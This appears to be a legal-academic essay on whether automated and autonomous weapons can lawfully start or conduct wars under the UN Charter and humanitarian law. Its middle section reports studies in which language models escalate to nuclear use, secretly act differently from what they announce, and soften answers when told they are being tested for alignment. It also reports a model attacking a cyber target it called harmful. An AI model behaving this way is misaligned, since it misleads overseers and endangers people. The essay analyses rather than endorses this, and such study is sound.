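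The "but for" test used in the first step has a weakness that matters for automated weapons. Suppose two allied states' systems fire at the same radar at the same moment, and either missile alone would have destroyed it. Neither state passes the test, because the other's missile would have destroyed the radar anyway. Buchan notes an alternative test that would solve this problem, but finds little sign that international courts have adopted it.

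### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed it was a military aircraft coming to attack them. Accounts differ on whether the ship's computer was to blame. Buchan writes that the air defence system misidentified the plane, and Leys that the crew relied on the system's reports. According to Kahn and colleagues, the computer identified the plane correctly but the crew rejected the identification. The two governments' legal arguments did not depend on which account was right, as one would expect from Johnston's view.

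The United States said it had acted in self-defence. According to RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021), the US Department of Defense found that the ship's crew had made an honest and reasonable mistake and had not been negligent. Several other states, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, seemed to accept that such a mistake might not make a state responsible. The UN's civil aviation agency condemned the use of force, but its investigation did not determine whether the mistake was honest or reasonable.

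Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice and argued that the Americans had shot down the airliner on purpose. It added that even a mistake would have been grossly negligent and would not have made the act "any less unlawful". Buchan cites this as support for a rule that covers negligent force, but that phrase fits objective responsibility just as well. The two countries settled in 1996, before the Court ruled, and the United States paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

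Flight 655 can't settle whether Article 2(4) requires intention, because the crew that shot it down did intend to hit an Iranian aircraft, though they were wrong about which kind. The harder question in the case is whether a state can rely on self-defence when nobody was attacking it. Leys thinks not, because a shot can't be necessary to repel an attack that never happened. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, tentatively allows a narrow exception for honest and reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot reactions with no time to deliberate.

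Governments' statements after such incidents are an uncertain guide to the law, because a claim of error can be politically useful. As Leys points out, blaming a technical fault may let leaders avoid a war without looking weak at home. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" commander had done it by mistake.

### A false alarm across a border

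Suppose a country's automated air defence mistakes a flock of geese for incoming rockets. It traces their supposed launch to an army base in a neighbouring country and fires a salvo that kills 40 soldiers there. Nobody approved the salvo, and the neighbour had done nothing.

If the rules of attribution treat the system's conduct as the state's, then on Johnston's reasoning this case is the same as one in which a tired officer misreads a radar screen. For Buchan, the attack is a use of force if a reasonable state would have foreseen it. A reasonable state probably would have, because false alarms are a familiar problem in air defence and the government chose to let the sensors trigger the missiles. The answer is less clear for supporters of the hostile intent requirement. Nobody wanted to hit the neighbour that day, but the commander who switched the system on did intend to hit it if it attacked.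 If a conditional intention is enough, these supporters would also find a breach.

Forty deaths at a military base would probably make this an armed attack. If the salvo had destroyed an empty hut, it might be an unlawful use of force without being an armed attack, except on the American view. The deaths of a few soldiers on patrol would be a borderline case. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia held that local border clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even if people die. Leys suggests treating minor strikes by autonomous weapons in a similar way, so that the victim could hold the other state responsible but could not respond with force. This might prevent a software fault from starting a war, but the victim would have to trust that a fault had caused the strike.

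Whether the neighbour may respond to the loss of its 40 soldiers depends largely on what happens next. If missiles keep arriving, it may destroy the launchers, whatever the reason for the attack. If the first government calls within minutes, explains the error and proves that it has shut the system down, there is no longer an attack to stop, and a counterstrike would look like punishment. Johnston's conclusion is therefore limited to whether there was an armed attack. A machine's error doesn't change that, but the victim's knowledge of the error can change what it may lawfully do.

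Johnston's and Buchan's approaches could produce different results if the false alarm came from a hack that no reasonable state would have foreseen. For Buchan, the hack would break the chain of causation, so the government whose missiles were fired would not have breached Article 2(4). But if an armed attack is a grave form of the use of force, it seems to follow that the neighbour has not suffered an armed attack by that government, which is hard to accept when 40 soldiers are dead and more missiles are on the way. Someone who agrees with Buchan could avoid this conclusion by separating whether an attack is happening, which determines whether the victim may defend itself, from whether the other state is responsible for it. Under Johnston's test, the hack would not affect whether the threshold was met, although it might affect whose attack it was.

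A rule that excuses reasonable mistakes would cause a similar problem. If mistaking geese for an attack made the first salvo lawful, the neighbour would be defending itself against a lawful act, and the two states could both be lawfully firing at each other. It would make more sense for the mistake to reduce what the first state owes afterwards without removing the neighbour's right to defend itself.

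### What remains of the human-agency requirement

If Johnston is right, the law on the resort to force has no rule about who or what makes the decision. A state that lets a machine start a war may still break the law, but it does so because the war is illegal, as it would be if a human had decided to start it. Supporters of the human-agency requirement would need another legal basis for it, perhaps humanitarian law, a general principle or a new treaty.

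People who want humans to control decisions to use force should probably not favor an intention requirement in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. If an attack were a use of force only when a human intended it, a state could escape the prohibition by leaving the decision to a machine, and governments would have a reason to remove people from these decisions.

The best reply to Johnston is that a state has duties beyond those set by the definitions of force and armed attack. Lewis, who co-wrote *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, argues in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that international law presupposes human beings as its legal agents, and that people must be able to understand and assess any use of AI in armed conflict. His argument is about armed conflict, but the Charter gives some support for extending it to the decision to start one. Article 2 also requires states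 to carry out their obligations in good faith and to settle their disputes peacefully. A government whose machine starts a war before anyone has considered a peaceful solution has arguably not tried to do either. On this view, the Charter doesn't mention human decision-makers because its drafters in 1945 assumed that all decision-makers would be human.

This reply shows that people must take the Charter seriously at some point, but not that they must do so just before each launch. A government could say that it considered its duties when designing the system, testing it and deciding when to switch it on. Lubin (2025) gives that answer some support in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, arguing that developers build legal interpretations and value judgements into military technology in peacetime, and that these choices can shape later decisions in battle. An engineer who sets how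 many radar contacts count as an attack is, in effect, interpreting Article 51, perhaps years before the system fires. But Lubin also criticises the law for concentrating on how wars start and how states fight them, and paying too little attention to the peacetime preparations in which people make those choices.

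## Whether a machine can judge that force is necessary and proportionate

When a state uses force in self-defence, the force must be necessary and proportionate, whether a president or a computer made the decision. A common objection to machine-made decisions is that computers can't apply these tests. This objection contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that machines would apply the tests badly, which better machines could disprove. The second is that a machine's output is not a judgement at all, however accurate it is.

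### What a defending state must establish

Article 51 of the UN Charter makes self-defence depend on an armed attack, and Roscini sorts the cases by timing. While an attack is under way, the victim may use force to stop it. Once the attack has ended, a late response is an illegal reprisal unless the attack was one of a series that will probably continue. Whether a state may use force before an attack has started is in dispute. Several scholars would allow it against an imminent attack, meaning one that is unavoidable and so close that there is no time for any other response. Roscini finds no legal basis for force against an attack that is merely possible.

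The classic description of imminence comes from an 1841 letter by US Secretary of State Daniel Webster to a British diplomat about the sinking of the steamboat *Caroline*. Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some lawyers now prefer a looser test, which Deeks and colleagues describe as allowing a state to act in the last feasible window for stopping the attack.

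Webster's phrase makes more sense as a point about alternatives to force than as a literal test of whether there is time to deliberate. A computer that compares a thousand options in a second doesn't give an ambassador any more time to reach the other side's foreign ministry. Read literally, the phrase would mean that a fast computer could never act before an attack, because it always has a moment to deliberate.

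A government can show that force was necessary without first trying negotiations or sanctions, as long as it could reasonably expect them to fail. Lawyers almost always presume that force is necessary during an attack, but not once the attack is over. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that American measures were unnecessary because they began several months after the rebels' main offensive in El Salvador had failed. UN Security Council measures suspend the right to self-defence only if they are effective.

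Some lawyers judge proportionality by comparing the response with the attack. The Court seemed to do this in *Oil Platforms*, where it held that destroying two Iranian frigates, along with other vessels and aircraft, was out of proportion to the mining of one American warship, which had not sunk or lost any crew. Most scholars instead compare the response with the purpose of stopping the attack, since a victim may need more force than the attacker used. They consider the response's duration, geographic reach, targets, weapons and overall harm. The Court ruled against Uganda partly because Ugandan troops had answered cross-border raids by taking airports and towns hundreds of kilometres inside the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

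These tests involve several kinds of question, and a machine might be good at some of them and useless at others.

| What the state must settle | Kind of question | What the answer might depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Has an attack begun? | Fact | Radar tracks, or damage to a power station |
| Is an attack imminent, or likely to recur? | Prediction | Whether the troops at the border are bluffing |
| How sure must the government be before it fires? | Value judgement | How it weighs a needless war against a missed warning |
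| Would anything short of force work? | Prediction and diplomacy | Whether the other side would accept a ceasefire, and on what terms |
| Has the Security Council dealt with the threat? | Diplomacy and prediction | Whether the attacker will obey a resolution |
| Is the harm excessive for the purpose? | Prediction and value judgement | How many deaths abroad are acceptable to end rocket fire at home |

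A government can change the chance that diplomacy will work by changing what it offers. A system might put the chance that talks will succeed at 5%, but that estimate may be based on its own government offering nothing. If the president offered to pull troops back from the border, the chance might rise to 60%. Whether force is "necessary" therefore depends partly on what the government is willing to give up, and somebody with authority has to make the offer. Roscini adds that a victim state should normally demand that the attacker stop, unless the demand would be futile. A system that decided alone would have to send that demand itself or give an official enough time to do so.

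### Putting "reasonable" into code

Roscini's main argument against leaving these tests to AI is that they are difficult to turn into computer code. He relies partly on what engineers call the "semantic gap", the idea that an AI system can detect an object but can't understand concepts or reason abstractly. He takes this idea from a 2019 Red Cross paper and the phrase "discrete, binary decision trees" from Deeks and colleagues (2018).

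In this form, the argument is out of date. A large language model learns how people use the word "reasonable" from an enormous amount of text, which can include court judgments and legal textbooks. Its developers don't define the word in code. An official can give the model the *Nicaragua* judgment and a description of a crisis, and it will write an argument about whether force is necessary. Its argument may be poor, but not because programmers failed to reduce necessity to a decision tree.

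Some older objections still apply to language models. Deeks and colleagues pointed out that a state that hesitates to use force would train its system on different examples from a state that reads the Charter permissively. A language model still reflects that choice, but the choice is harder to find because the model's working definition of "necessary" is spread across billions of numbers rather than written by hand as a rule that a lawyer can read and object to.

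There is also little experience to learn from. States have suffered relatively few recognised armed attacks since 1945, and the circumstances differ so much that one case may be a poor guide to another. A language model can learn from histories and memoirs as well as from a labelled dataset, but these sources don't supply the outcomes needed to check its forecasts. If a state fires, nobody finds out whether talks would have worked. Human leaders learn from the same limited record, so this is a reason to be modest about their predictions too.

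An enemy that knows how a system tends to respond can also exploit it. In an example from Deeks and colleagues, an attacker takes over computers in a third country's critical infrastructure and uses them to attack the victim. The attacker adds fake communications so that the victim's software strikes back at the third country, which then feels compelled to respond. If a system analyzes news and intercepted messages as well as network traffic, the attacker has more ways to deceive it.

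Deeks and colleagues were less pessimistic than Roscini's use of their work suggests. They thought software could detect a live cyber attack fairly easily, and that judging proportionality was similar enough to existing estimates of collateral damage that a solution might be "only a matter of time". They were much more doubtful that an algorithm could predict a conventional attack, because states often threaten force without meaning to use it. If a response has to be faster than a human can manage, they would let the software do the minimum needed to halt the attack until a person can evaluate the situation, and would leave any wider counter-offensive to political and military leaders. This division is sensible because halting an attack that has already begun depends mainly on facts, while a counter-offensive depends on nearly everything else in the table.

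Tests of how well language models apply the law have mostly concerned the conduct of war. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) put 519 questions based on American military doctrine, including the law of war and the rules of engagement, to 21 models and found that their results varied substantially. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measured legal risk in military decisions but expressly left out the rules on when states may use force. A model could do well on both tests and still be very poor at applying Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence.

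### Earlier warnings and earlier wars

Roscini's second argument is that AI would bring as many problems as benefits even if it could handle the concepts of necessity and proportionality. One benefit is that software could estimate the civilian deaths and environmental damage different weapons would cause, or the chance that an attacker will strike again, much as some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A state must judge necessity on the information reasonably available to it, so better tools could also raise the standard of care that others expect.

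But better prediction might also tempt states to fight sooner. Roscini discusses a suggestion by Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard that the law should let states act earlier if AI can foresee attacks earlier. On this view, if a system concluded from a leader's past, erratic behaviour and military strength that he would sooner or later invade his neighbour, the neighbour might be entitled to remove him now.

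Roscini replies that this confuses a probability with a certainty. His better argument is that an early warning, even a perfectly accurate one, makes force harder to justify because it leaves more time to prevent the attack peacefully. A government whose system predicted an invasion two years ahead would have that time to negotiate, find allies and strengthen its border.

He also worries that a machine would lack the caution and empathy that sometimes stop people from firing. His example is the Soviet submarine officer who refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although American depth charges were exploding nearby. The example only partly supports his point, because the submarine's commander, who wanted to fire, was also human.

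### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models choose between force and restraint. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of imaginary nations, and all of them escalated; a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

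At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games, but did so in every game that had a time limit.

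The rules explain some of this. Territory generally went to the side that escalated further, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they had good reason to conclude that restraint led to defeat. The scenarios also cast one side as an aggressor and told some players that their opportunity might never return. A human playing to win under those rules might have used nuclear weapons too. Payne's results are stronger evidence that a model's restraint can give way under pressure than that models are inclined towards nuclear war.

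*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found far less nuclear use. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording. They put each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a nuclear-armed state either to take no forceful action or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

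Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. These figures don't contradict Payne's, because they measure single recommendations, while Payne's count any long game with at least one nuclear strike.

The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants a machine to apply a legal test. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may reflect real strategy, since some states openly threaten early nuclear use. But Article 51 gives every state the same right,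 so a difference in doctrine can't by itself make force more necessary.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, ran an experiment whose results are easier to compare with the law. He told each of 20 models that it led a country and was deciding whether to start a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. He set each of five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to low or high. The models rated their willingness to order the war from 0 to 100. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times without the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times with it, for 12,800 ratings in total.

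The average rating was 20.7 without the sentence and 7.3 with it. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success and public support had less effect, not because civilian victims had more effect in every model.

Chupilkin's scenario has a clear legal answer. A war to force a change of policy is not self-defence, and without the Security Council's authorisation it is illegal however likely it is to succeed. The lawful rating is therefore 0 in all 32 cases. Chupilkin did not ask the models about the law, and a rating of 20 is not a decision to go to war. Still, the chance of success was the main influence on most models' ratings, though it should have made no difference.

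### What a simulation can show about lawful judgement

None of these studies measured whether a model can tell lawful self-defence from unlawful force. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human baseline to compare the models' answers with. Their fixed options also left out conditional negotiation, consulting allies and asking for more information, which are the kinds of alternatives that anyone applying a necessity test has to consider. In a small sample where models could reject the listed options, they did so in 19% of the escalation answers, and often proposed a combination such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

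Simulations are better at showing whether a model meets a minimum condition for applying any law. Its answer shouldn't depend on legally irrelevant things, such as being told about a test or the language of the question. Yet according to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. The models in these studies often failed to meet this condition. We don't know how often cabinet ministers would fail to meet it, because nobody has repeatedly asked the same ministers the same question.

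A more useful experiment would start from the facts of a real dispute and change one detail at a time. The model's answer should probably change if the attack ended six months ago instead of this morning, but it shouldn't change if only the attacker's name is different. Researchers could put the same questions to international lawyers and compare their mistakes and disagreements with the model's. Even then, the experiment would test written advice on facts that somebody had already selected, whereas in a real crisis most of the job may be working out which reports are true.

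### Renic on the wrong questions

Neil Renic is concerned about what AI does to the people who use it. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026), he examines two principles from the just war tradition, a long-running body of moral thought about war. A state shouldn't start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and it should avoid limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Both principles seem ideal for AI because they require estimating probabilities, which people have done poorly. Renic recalls that in February 2022 many Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly.

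Renic argues that an estimate of whether force will succeed depends on a political choice about what success means. For Ukraine, it might mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. In Libya in 2011, a good forecasting system would have correctly predicted an easy military victory for NATO, but that forecast would not have addressed the country's political collapse afterwards. Renic fears that leaders who receive a precise number will stop asking what it measures, as American officials did in Vietnam when they relied on counts of enemy dead.

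The Vietnam example also shows a weakness in his argument, because those officials lost sight of the political questions without AI. And a government could ask a language model what might happen to Libya after the war. Renic relies on historical evidence and has no experiment showing that AI advice makes leaders less wise. But people tend to defer to automated advice, which makes his worry plausible, and his remedies would be useful in any case. He wants governments to keep some deliberate inefficiency in the process so that people have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. He also wants governments to find out at which points officials lose the ability or the inclination to overrule the system.

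Neither of Renic's principles is a legal condition of self-defence, and a country may lawfully resist an invasion even if it expects to lose. His point about success still applies to proportionality, which depends on the purpose of the response. Stopping today's rockets may take one strike on a launcher, while preventing rocket fire for ten years might take an occupation. The law rules out punishment and general deterrence as aims, but it leaves some room between stopping the current attack and preventing future ones. Somebody has to choose the aim before a machine can estimate how much force it would take.

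### Bad judgement or no judgement

The evidence so far mostly supports the claim that machines would judge badly, or at least inconsistently. But it concerns particular models, and newer ones have already replaced several of them. If a future system gave stable answers, ignored irrelevant details and agreed with experienced lawyers as often as those lawyers agree with one another, this part of the competence argument would fail.

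People who want a permanent rule therefore tend to say that a machine's output isn't a judgement, however good it is. On this view, judging that force is necessary means taking a position on what is worth killing for, and a system that produces the sentence "force is necessary" has taken no position. For example, in one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" while choosing an option called Expanded Nuclear Campaign, and the careful wording did little to restrain the choice.

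Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a target in a cyber test, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. When a person does something she has called wrong, we say that she acted against her judgement. With a model, it is hard to know which of the two outputs, if either, should count as its judgement. This is again a failure of consistency, which better training might fix, so it can't show that machines are incapable of judgement in principle.

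The law of self-defence also gives less support to the "no judgement" claim than one might expect. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice called necessity "strict and objective" and said this leaves no room for any "measure of discretion". Roscini thinks this is hard to reconcile with opaque AI systems, whose conclusions are hard to review. But the same standard can also support the opposite conclusion. If a court decides for itself whether force was necessary, a sincere human judgement doesn't make a wrong decision lawful, and a correct decision is lawful even if the decision-maker reached it by luck.

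Opacity is still a practical problem, because a state may have to justify itself to the Security Council, its allies or a court. Roscini, like Deeks and colleagues, argues that a system should show the grounds for its estimate, not just state that an attack is 90% likely. Deeks and colleagues add that a well-designed system might give a better explanation than an official who appeals to experience or intuition. A written explanation would help the state make its case, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that only a being who understands what killing means may decide to kill. That belief concerns who is entitled to decide, which the tests of necessity and proportionality don't settle.

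## Whether humanitarian law requires a person to judge each attack

Unlike the law of self-defence, humanitarian law has a rule addressed to the people who make the decisions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places several of its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If current law already requires humans to judge attacks, the requirement most likely comes from those words, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies on them. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but customary law still binds it, and Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, consider most of the Protocol's rules on attack to be customary.

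### The rules on attack

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank nearly always meets this test. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out that a civilian bus meets it only while an army is using the bus to move troops. People's status changes too. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. If there is real doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat him as one.

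The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule concerns what an attacker could reasonably foresee. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths does not break the rule if fifteen people unpredictably die, as long as five would not have been excessive. The military advantage of hitting a target also changes during a war. Destroying a command post matters more at the start than when the enemy is close to defeat, so five civilian deaths that would be lawful early in the war might be unlawful near its end.

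Article 57 also requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians unless circumstances prevent it. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

### What the wording settles

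Only people could plan an attack in 1977, so the drafters of Article 57 had no more reason to consider software than the Vienna Convention's drafters did when they wrote "person". But Article 57 also imposes duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, and a machine owes no legal duties. If software alone planned and decided on an attack, this part of the article would bind nobody, and a state could avoid these duties by using such software. It makes more sense to read the article as requiring a human to plan or decide on every attack.

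The article covers people who plan an attack as well as people who decide on it, so it applies to an officer who sends an autonomous weapon into an area without choosing the target. Other provisions don't mention individuals. Article 48 places the duty of distinction on "the Parties to the conflict". The duty to call off an attack applies "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, without specifying to whom. A munition that detected a civilian bus and turned away would arguably satisfy that wording.

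How much a person may judge at once depends on what counts as an attack. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could mean a single strike or a whole night's mission. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, treats each time a weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Activating a weapon that strikes twelve targets might therefore begin twelve attacks, each of which has to be lawful. The ICRC reasons partly that people must make the legal assessments and cannot make them after activation. This assumes, without proving, that the assessments must be made by people. But several rules in a 1996 protocol on landmines similarly apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

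If a mission of twelve strikes counted as one attack, a commander could excuse a strike that gained little and killed two civilians by pointing to the success of the other eleven. Several states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, hold that attackers should assess military advantage for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for connected strikes, such as those against the radars of one air defence system, but not for unrelated targets that a weapon happens to find.

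Mines are the best evidence that existing law does not require a person to judge each target. Nobody chooses who or what will set off a contact mine, but states agreed rules for using sea mines in 1907 and landmines in 1980 and 1996, including limits on how long some mines stay active. The landmine rules came after Article 57. If that article had required a human decision about each target, every victim-activated mine would already have been illegal, and regulating them would have had little point. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines altogether had to write a new treaty in 1997.

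### The duty to exercise discretion

Benvenisti and Lieblich use administrative law to reach a stricter conclusion. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, Lieblich (2016) presented the five-step argument to government experts in Geneva.

1. A state that attacks in a modern war is exercising executive power over individuals, including foreigners.
2. Officials who exercise such power must consider each case and may not bind their discretion in advance.
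3. In war, the duty of "constant care" expresses this requirement, and it lasts until the moment before somebody pulls the trigger.
4. An autonomous weapon follows decisions that people programmed beforehand and cannot exercise discretion itself.
5. Such a weapon may therefore not make the final decision to kill, even if it usually hits the right people.

The idea that war is a form of government fits some wars better than others. Lieblich has in mind an advanced army fighting an armed group in a failing state, where no local government can protect civilians and the attacker decides their fate. He argues that a state may not treat foreign civilians in ways it would never treat its own, and cites as an example of domestic treatment a 1995 European rule that gave individuals a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. The argument is harder to apply to Russia's war against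 Ukraine, where both sides have a functioning government and a large army. Still, civilians in Kharkiv have no more say over Russian strikes than villagers in a failing state have over American ones.

The rule against binding discretion is justified on the grounds that considering a person's own case shows her respect, and that officials can't foresee complicated situations well enough to settle them all in advance. But administrative law does let officials follow policies. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), an English case that Lieblich cites, a ministry had refused grants for any item that cost less than £25. The House of Lords allowed this, as long as officials remained willing to listen to anybody with something new to say. Defenders of autonomous weapons could use the case, but only for weapons that can take in new information about the person in front of them, such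 as a soldier raising his hands to surrender.

The third step relies heavily on the words "constant care", which don't mention discretion, and Lieblich claims only that this duty is "reminiscent" of the administrative one. If constant care required a fresh human decision just before every impact, it would also call into question weapons that few people think illegal. Lieblich answers that a bullet or shell lands too soon for circumstances to change. That is true of a bullet, but Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, and a street can fill with people during such a flight. Lieblich also suggests that landmines may be indiscriminate precisely because they bind discretion, which is hard to reconcile with the treaties that allow some of them.

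Defenders of these weapons also say that the commander exercises discretion when she launches one. Lieblich replies that if she cannot predict what the weapon will do, she has not really decided, and if she can predict it exactly, the weapon must be too simple to apply the rules of war. But she may be able to predict it only partly. She may know from tests that the weapon attacks only one type of tank, and how often it makes mistakes, without knowing which tank it will find. That may be all she needs to know in an empty desert, but probably not in a town.

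Human soldiers do not always exercise discretion either. An order is meant to stop its recipient from reconsidering the decision, and a gunner who fires at a set of coordinates does not consider any individual person. But he can still refuse a plainly unlawful order, even in a situation nobody foresaw. Lieblich's conclusion applies to weapons only "as long as" they lack metacognition, the ability to reflect on their own thinking, so it would not support a permanent ban if machines acquired that ability.

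### The ICRC's case for human assessment

The ICRC reasons that because states and armed groups are abstract entities, only people can apply the law on their behalf. Machines may carry out technical tasks, such as measuring speed or heat, but people must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. The ICRC bases this argument on the rules of attack. It leaves aside human dignity and the Martens clause, a provision that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no treaty applies.

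Unlike Lieblich, the ICRC accepts that a person can make the assessment before activating the weapon. But the person must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, taking account of changes she could reasonably foresee. This becomes harder the longer the weapon is active, the larger its area, and the more types of target it can strike.

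The type of target matters because an autonomous weapon searches for a general "target profile", such as a shape or a radar signature. An enemy submarine's sonar signature differs from a merchant ship's, and the submarine remains a military objective wherever it goes. But a utility truck carrying soldiers may look the same as one carrying a family out of the war zone. The ICRC therefore wants a new treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

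Its claim about current law is more cautious. It says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations, but it does not call every such use illegal. A report by the Swiss politician Damien Cottier for a Council of Europe committee goes further, proposing universal recognition that existing law already prohibits lethal weapons that select and kill targets without meaningful human control. The proposal suggests that states do not yet agree on this.

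### Judgement exercised beforehand

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both worked at the US Naval War College, accept that the law calls for subjective judgements that machines were unlikely to be able to make for the foreseeable future. They argue that people make these judgements earlier, when they program the weapon and when a commander decides to deploy it.

For proportionality, an officer might set a limit on the civilian harm that the weapon may cause when it destroys a tank. Schmitt and Thurnher think a limit of one civilian would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The weapon then estimates the harm from a strike and holds its fire if the estimate exceeds the limit. Similarly, it could hold its fire when doubt about whether a person is a combatant exceeds a set level. Doubt would be higher for a figure the size of a child and lower for one firing a gun. The commander has to know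 these settings, decide whether they suit the place and the day, and change them or use something else if they don't.

The legal standard is reasonableness. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason to demand perfection from a machine when the law doesn't demand it from a pilot. They also accept that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates without new human input, because conditions in the target area change.

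Their strongest argument concerns the duty to choose the least harmful weapon. Article 57 already forbids a commander to use an autonomous weapon if a crewed aircraft could achieve the same result with fewer civilian deaths and no significant extra risk to its crew. But sometimes the autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians. A complete ban would then leave the commander with the more harmful aircraft, which she could lawfully use because she would have no less harmful option.

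Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, denied that targeting involves value judgements that a machine could not make. He had seen many violations in real wars, all committed by people, and wrote that "only human beings can be inhuman". In his view, an engineer in a peaceful workplace is more likely to respect the law than a soldier under fire, and a machine with no survival instinct can wait until it has established that a target is legitimate.

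He attaches strict conditions. The weapon must be able to perceive the facts the rules depend on, apply the rules to those facts, and do nothing its makers did not want. People must also constantly update it on military advantage. This last condition could bring back much of the human judgement that autonomy was supposed to replace. For example, the value of destroying a bridge depends on the general's plan, so somebody has to reassess the bridge whenever the plan changes.

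Schmitt and Thurnher face a similar difficulty, since they say military advantage generally has to be judged case by case. They would solve it by making the preset limit either adjustable or very conservative. A limit of zero civilian deaths would avoid most proportionality problems, but it would keep the weapon from attacking in many places where an army might want to use it.

These writers are closer to the ICRC than one might expect from the public argument over "killer robots". Both place the human judgement at or before the weapon's activation, and both think it becomes less reliable with time. They disagree about how many different situations one judgement can cover.

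### A ship's gun and incoming missiles

A close-in weapon system is a warship's last defence against missiles. The American version, Phalanx, can detect an incoming missile by its speed and altitude and fire at it automatically. The crew can supervise the gun and stop it, but they may have no time to consider each missile.

A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles seems to break no rule of attack. A missile is a military objective by nature and stays one until it explodes. Nobody is on board, and on the open sea there may be no civilians for miles. The captain can judge in advance that shooting down anything that flies like a missile will be lawful, because the possible outcomes are few and similar. Even Lieblich insists on a human decision only "when human lives are affected". Anyone who thinks a person must judge each target has to either call this gun illegal or explain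 why missiles are an exception.

The captain's judgement can go out of date. If the ship sails from the open sea to a harbour beside an airport, she has to judge again whether the gun could mistake an aircraft for a missile, and she may have to switch off its automatic mode. Asking the crew to approve every shot would not remove the danger, because people also misidentify aircraft, as the crew of a US warship did when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

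### A munition searching a town

UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked retreating troops with drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition that flies over an area until it finds something to attack. According to the extract in the ICRC's casebook, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to their operators. The extract does not establish that any of them selected a human target by itself.

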